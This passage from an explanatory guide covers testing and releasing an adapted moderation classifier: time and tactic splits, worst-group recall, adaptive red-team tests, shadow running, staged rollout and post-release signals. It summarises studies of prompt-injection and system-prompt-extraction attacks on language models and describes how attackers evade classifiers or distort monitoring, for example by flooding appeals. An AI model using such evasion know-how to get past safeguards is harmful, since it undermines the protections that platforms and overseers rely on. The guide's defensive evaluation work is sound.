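The alternatives all involve running the classifier on examples. The best option is to keep a test set of old harmful posts, if law and policy allow it. Catching all of even 59 such posts would support a claim of recall above 95% on similar tactics. A team that has to delete its posts can ask the vendor, or another team that is allowed to keep such material, to run the adapted classifier on it and return only the counts.

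Synthetic old cases are easier to get than real ones because a language model can write them from policy documents and incident reports. But they tend to contain the obvious features of a tactic, so high recall on them is weak evidence that the classifier catches real cases. Low recall is more informative, because a classifier that misses the obvious version of a tactic probably misses real cases too.

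The team can also run the source classifier in parallel and review posts that it flags and the adapted one doesn't. An adaptive SVM computes the source score for every input anyway, so this adds almost no work besides the review. The comparison reveals forgetting only when an old tactic reappears in traffic. For the most serious harms, the team can flag every post that either classifier flags. This preserves all of the source classifier's detections, and the false-positive rate is at most the sum of the two classifiers' rates.

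### Splitting by time and by tactic

A random split puts posts from the same week and campaign in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can score well by recognising what it has already seen. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on malware detectors using 259,230 Android apps. The detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 to 2018, with malware kept at about 10% of the total. Performance fell by as much as 50% compared with the usual tests. Those tests inflated results partly by including future malware in the training data, where a single variant of a family can help a detector recognise many later ones, and partly by using unrealistic proportions of malware.

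Even this test was easier than real use in one respect, because Kan and colleagues left out apps that only a few antivirus engines had reported, about 9% of the collection. In content moderation, the equivalent would be to drop every post on which reviewers disagree.

A team with 40 labels from four weeks can adapt the classifier and choose its threshold using the first three weeks, and test it on the fourth. It can then refit on all 40 labels for release, but the test results will be from the earlier version, which was fitted without the fourth week's labels.

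Splitting by tactic means leaving every example of one tactic out of training, then testing on those examples. Results vary widely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports an average recall of 99.98% on four held-out families of attack, with no false alarms. But all four families are attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, and the harmless prompts for training and testing appear to come from one collection. Each test had about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the result supports a false-positive rate below 0.3%, but only for similar prompts.

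A team that writes its own difficult harmless cases should therefore also test on harmless cases that somebody else collected. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is text written to override a language model's instructions. One detector had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out data but flagged about a third of harmless, security-related prompts from public collections. Adding difficult harmless prompts to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on similarly curated prompts, but the false-positive rate on the public prompts stayed far above the 10% target. No threshold gave any of their three trained detectors both an F1 of 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts.

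*Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a protocol that fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate, removes duplicates across datasets, and holds out whole datasets to test whether the threshold still works on them.

### Reporting the worst group

An average can hide a high failure rate on one kind of input. The Gemini attention probe that missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts had a weighted average error of only 3.53%. Kramár and colleagues had weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and the probe raised very few false alarms. Fomin also found that holding out a dataset lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points, depending on the dataset.

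The groups should cover tactics, languages, post lengths and the communities most likely to be wrongly flagged. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) lists multilingual and culturally specific prompts among the recurring weaknesses of guard systems.

When test groups are small, the worst group's measured recall tends to be lower than its true recall. If a classifier has a true recall of 90% on each of ten groups, and the test has 20 posts per group, there is a 76% chance that at least one group's measured recall is 80% or lower. The team should report the counts and collect more posts for the worst group before concluding that the classifier fails there.

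### Letting testers respond to the classifier

Held-out tactics are still fixed in advance, whereas in an adaptive test, people or programs see the adapted classifier's decisions and change their inputs in response. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two kinds of test on defences for AI agents. With one underlying model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. With another model, the gap was 11.5 points. For some defences, the attack success rate was low in the fixed tests but reached 50% in the adaptive ones, so a team that chose by the fixed results could have picked a weak defence.

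An attack success rate means little without a measure of the attackers' effort. *IH-Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which 127 paid workers repeatedly refined their attacks on a language model and on a retrained version of it, with a bounty for success. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original, with an average of 33 attempts per task. Against the retrained version, they succeeded on only 11.7%, despite averaging 52 attempts per task.

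A moderation team can do this on a smaller scale. It gives testers the same access as an ordinary user, fixes the number of attempts, and has a reviewer confirm that each successful post still breaks the rules. The team should keep some of the successful posts out of training and use them to test the next version. If every tester fails, the 3/n rule doesn't give an upper limit on real attackers' success rate, because real attackers may be more skilled, more patient or more numerous than the testers.

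### From test results to release

The team should write down its requirements before it sees any results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends this as the first step for developers of advanced AI, and suggests naming the attackers and assumptions each requirement covers. It also recommends involving third parties in gathering or assessing the evidence. Reporting failed predictions also helps. In their study of frozen thresholds, Shire and Kim published the outcomes of all 107 predictions in their registry, including the wrong ones.

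Release can start with shadow running, where the adapted classifier scores live posts but nobody acts on its decisions. To compare it with the source classifier, the team only needs to label posts on which the two disagree, because harmful posts that both catch or both miss don't affect the difference between them. Suppose that in one day the adapted classifier alone flags 5,000 posts and the source classifier alone flags 3,000. Reviewers label 250 random posts from each group and find 10 harmful ones in the first and 1 in the second. The adapted classifier therefore catches roughly 200 − 12 = 188 more harmful posts a day, but also makes about 1,800 more false flags. Shadow running can't show how attackers will respond to the adapted classifier, because it doesn't yet affect which of their posts get through.

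A staged rollout limits the damage from mistakes that shadow running missed. The team might apply the adapted classifier to 5% of accounts, then 25%, then all of them. It should assign each account, instead of each post, to the old or new classifier, or an attacker could repost a message until the old one handled a copy. But attackers with many accounts can still move to those the old classifier covers, so a good result at 5% is weak evidence of how they will respond to the full release.

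Operators also need to set rollback criteria in advance, for example a false-positive rate above 2% on a random sample. With an adaptive SVM, rolling back means removing the delta function and restoring the old threshold. This reopens the gap that the adaptation closed, so attackers have a reason to provoke a rollback, perhaps by flooding the appeals system. A false-positive rate measured on a random sample is harder to manipulate than a count of complaints.

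The team should log the version of the labelled set, the settings and the threshold used for each release. For an adaptive SVM, it can also log which labels contributed most to a decision, because the correction for a post is a sum of terms α_i y_i K(x, x_i), one for each labelled example. These terms leave out a label's indirect effects on the other terms, so for a disputed decision the team should also refit the classifier without the suspected label.

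Such a log makes appeals more useful. If a reviewer upholds an appeal and traces the mistake to one wrong label, the team can rescore every post that label affected and restore those it wrongly removed, including posts whose authors never appealed.

### Signals to watch after release

The AI Security Institute's later paper, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, describes a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The safety case relies on a continuous signal of risk after release, such as repeated evaluations or rewards for reporting new attacks, so that developers can respond when the risk becomes unacceptable. Most moderation teams already have three cheaper signals, but attackers can distort all of them.

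| Signal | What a change usually suggests | How it misleads under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | More harm, or more false alarms | It falls when attackers evade the classifier, which looks like a fall in harm |
| Score distribution | New kinds of traffic | Evasive posts score like harmless ones, and a flood of odd but harmless posts can cause an alarm |
| Share of flags that reviewers overturn | More false alarms | It doesn't include missed posts, and coordinated appeals can raise it |

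The overturn rate can also stay low while the classifier is wrong, if reviewers don't recognise a community's harmless slang and confirm the flags.

Labelling a random sample of unflagged posts avoids these distortions, but it needs a lot of labels. If 3,000 unflagged posts contain no harmful ones, the harmful share is probably below 0.1%. On a platform with a million posts a day, the classifier could still be missing nearly 1,000 harmful posts a day, which might be almost all the harmful posts there are. Ruling out more than 100 a day would take about 30,000 labels. Sampling more heavily from new accounts or reported conversations can reduce the number of labels needed, as long as the team records the sampling rates. Running the held-out harmful posts through the classifier every week takes even less work and detects a sudden loss of recall on known tactics, though not on new ones.

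### A worked release decision with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A game platform handles a million chat messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Old tactics account for 600 of these, and a new coded term for the other 400. The team sets three requirements in advance. At 95% confidence, the false-positive rate must be below 2%, and recall on old tactics must be above 75%. The classifier must also flag no more than 5% of harmless messages from a community with similar slang.

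It then compares the source classifier, the same classifier with a lower threshold, and an adapted version. For the adaptive test, testers get 20 attempts at each of 40 tasks.

| Invented test result | Source | New threshold only | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 3,000 random harmless messages | 30 | 90 | 36 |
| Old tactics caught, out of 60 | 54 | 57 | 53 |
| New coded term caught, out of 60 | 6 | 15 | 48 |
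| Tasks on which testers failed to evade it, out of 40 | 4 | 8 | 18 |
| Harmless slang messages flagged, out of 100 | 2 | 6 | 9 |

On a day's traffic, the source classifier would catch about 580 harmful messages and raise 10,000 false alarms. The new threshold would catch 90 more but add 20,000 false alarms, or about 220 for each extra catch. The adapted classifier would catch 270 more and add 2,000 false alarms, or about 7 for each extra catch.

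That estimate assumes attackers don't react. If they evade the adapted classifier as well as the testers did, its recall on the new tactic falls from 80% to 45%. It would then catch 130 more harmful messages than the source classifier, with about 15 extra false alarms for each additional catch, which is still much better than the new threshold.

The new threshold fails the first requirement because its false-positive rate is about 3%. The adapted classifier meets the first two, since its results support a false-positive rate below 1.6% and a recall on old tactics above 79%. But it fails the third because it flags 9% of the harmless slang messages.

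The team therefore keeps using the source classifier to make decisions and runs the adapted one in shadow. It adds 20 correctly labelled harmless slang messages to the labelled set, refits the adapted classifier, and repeats the tests, using 100 new slang messages. This time it requires 95% confidence that the community's false-alarm rate is below 5%, which allows at most one false alarm among the 100. If the refitted classifier meets that standard and still passes the other tests, the team releases it to 5% of accounts. Otherwise, the team can still use it to send messages to reviewers who know the slang, but not to remove messages automatically.
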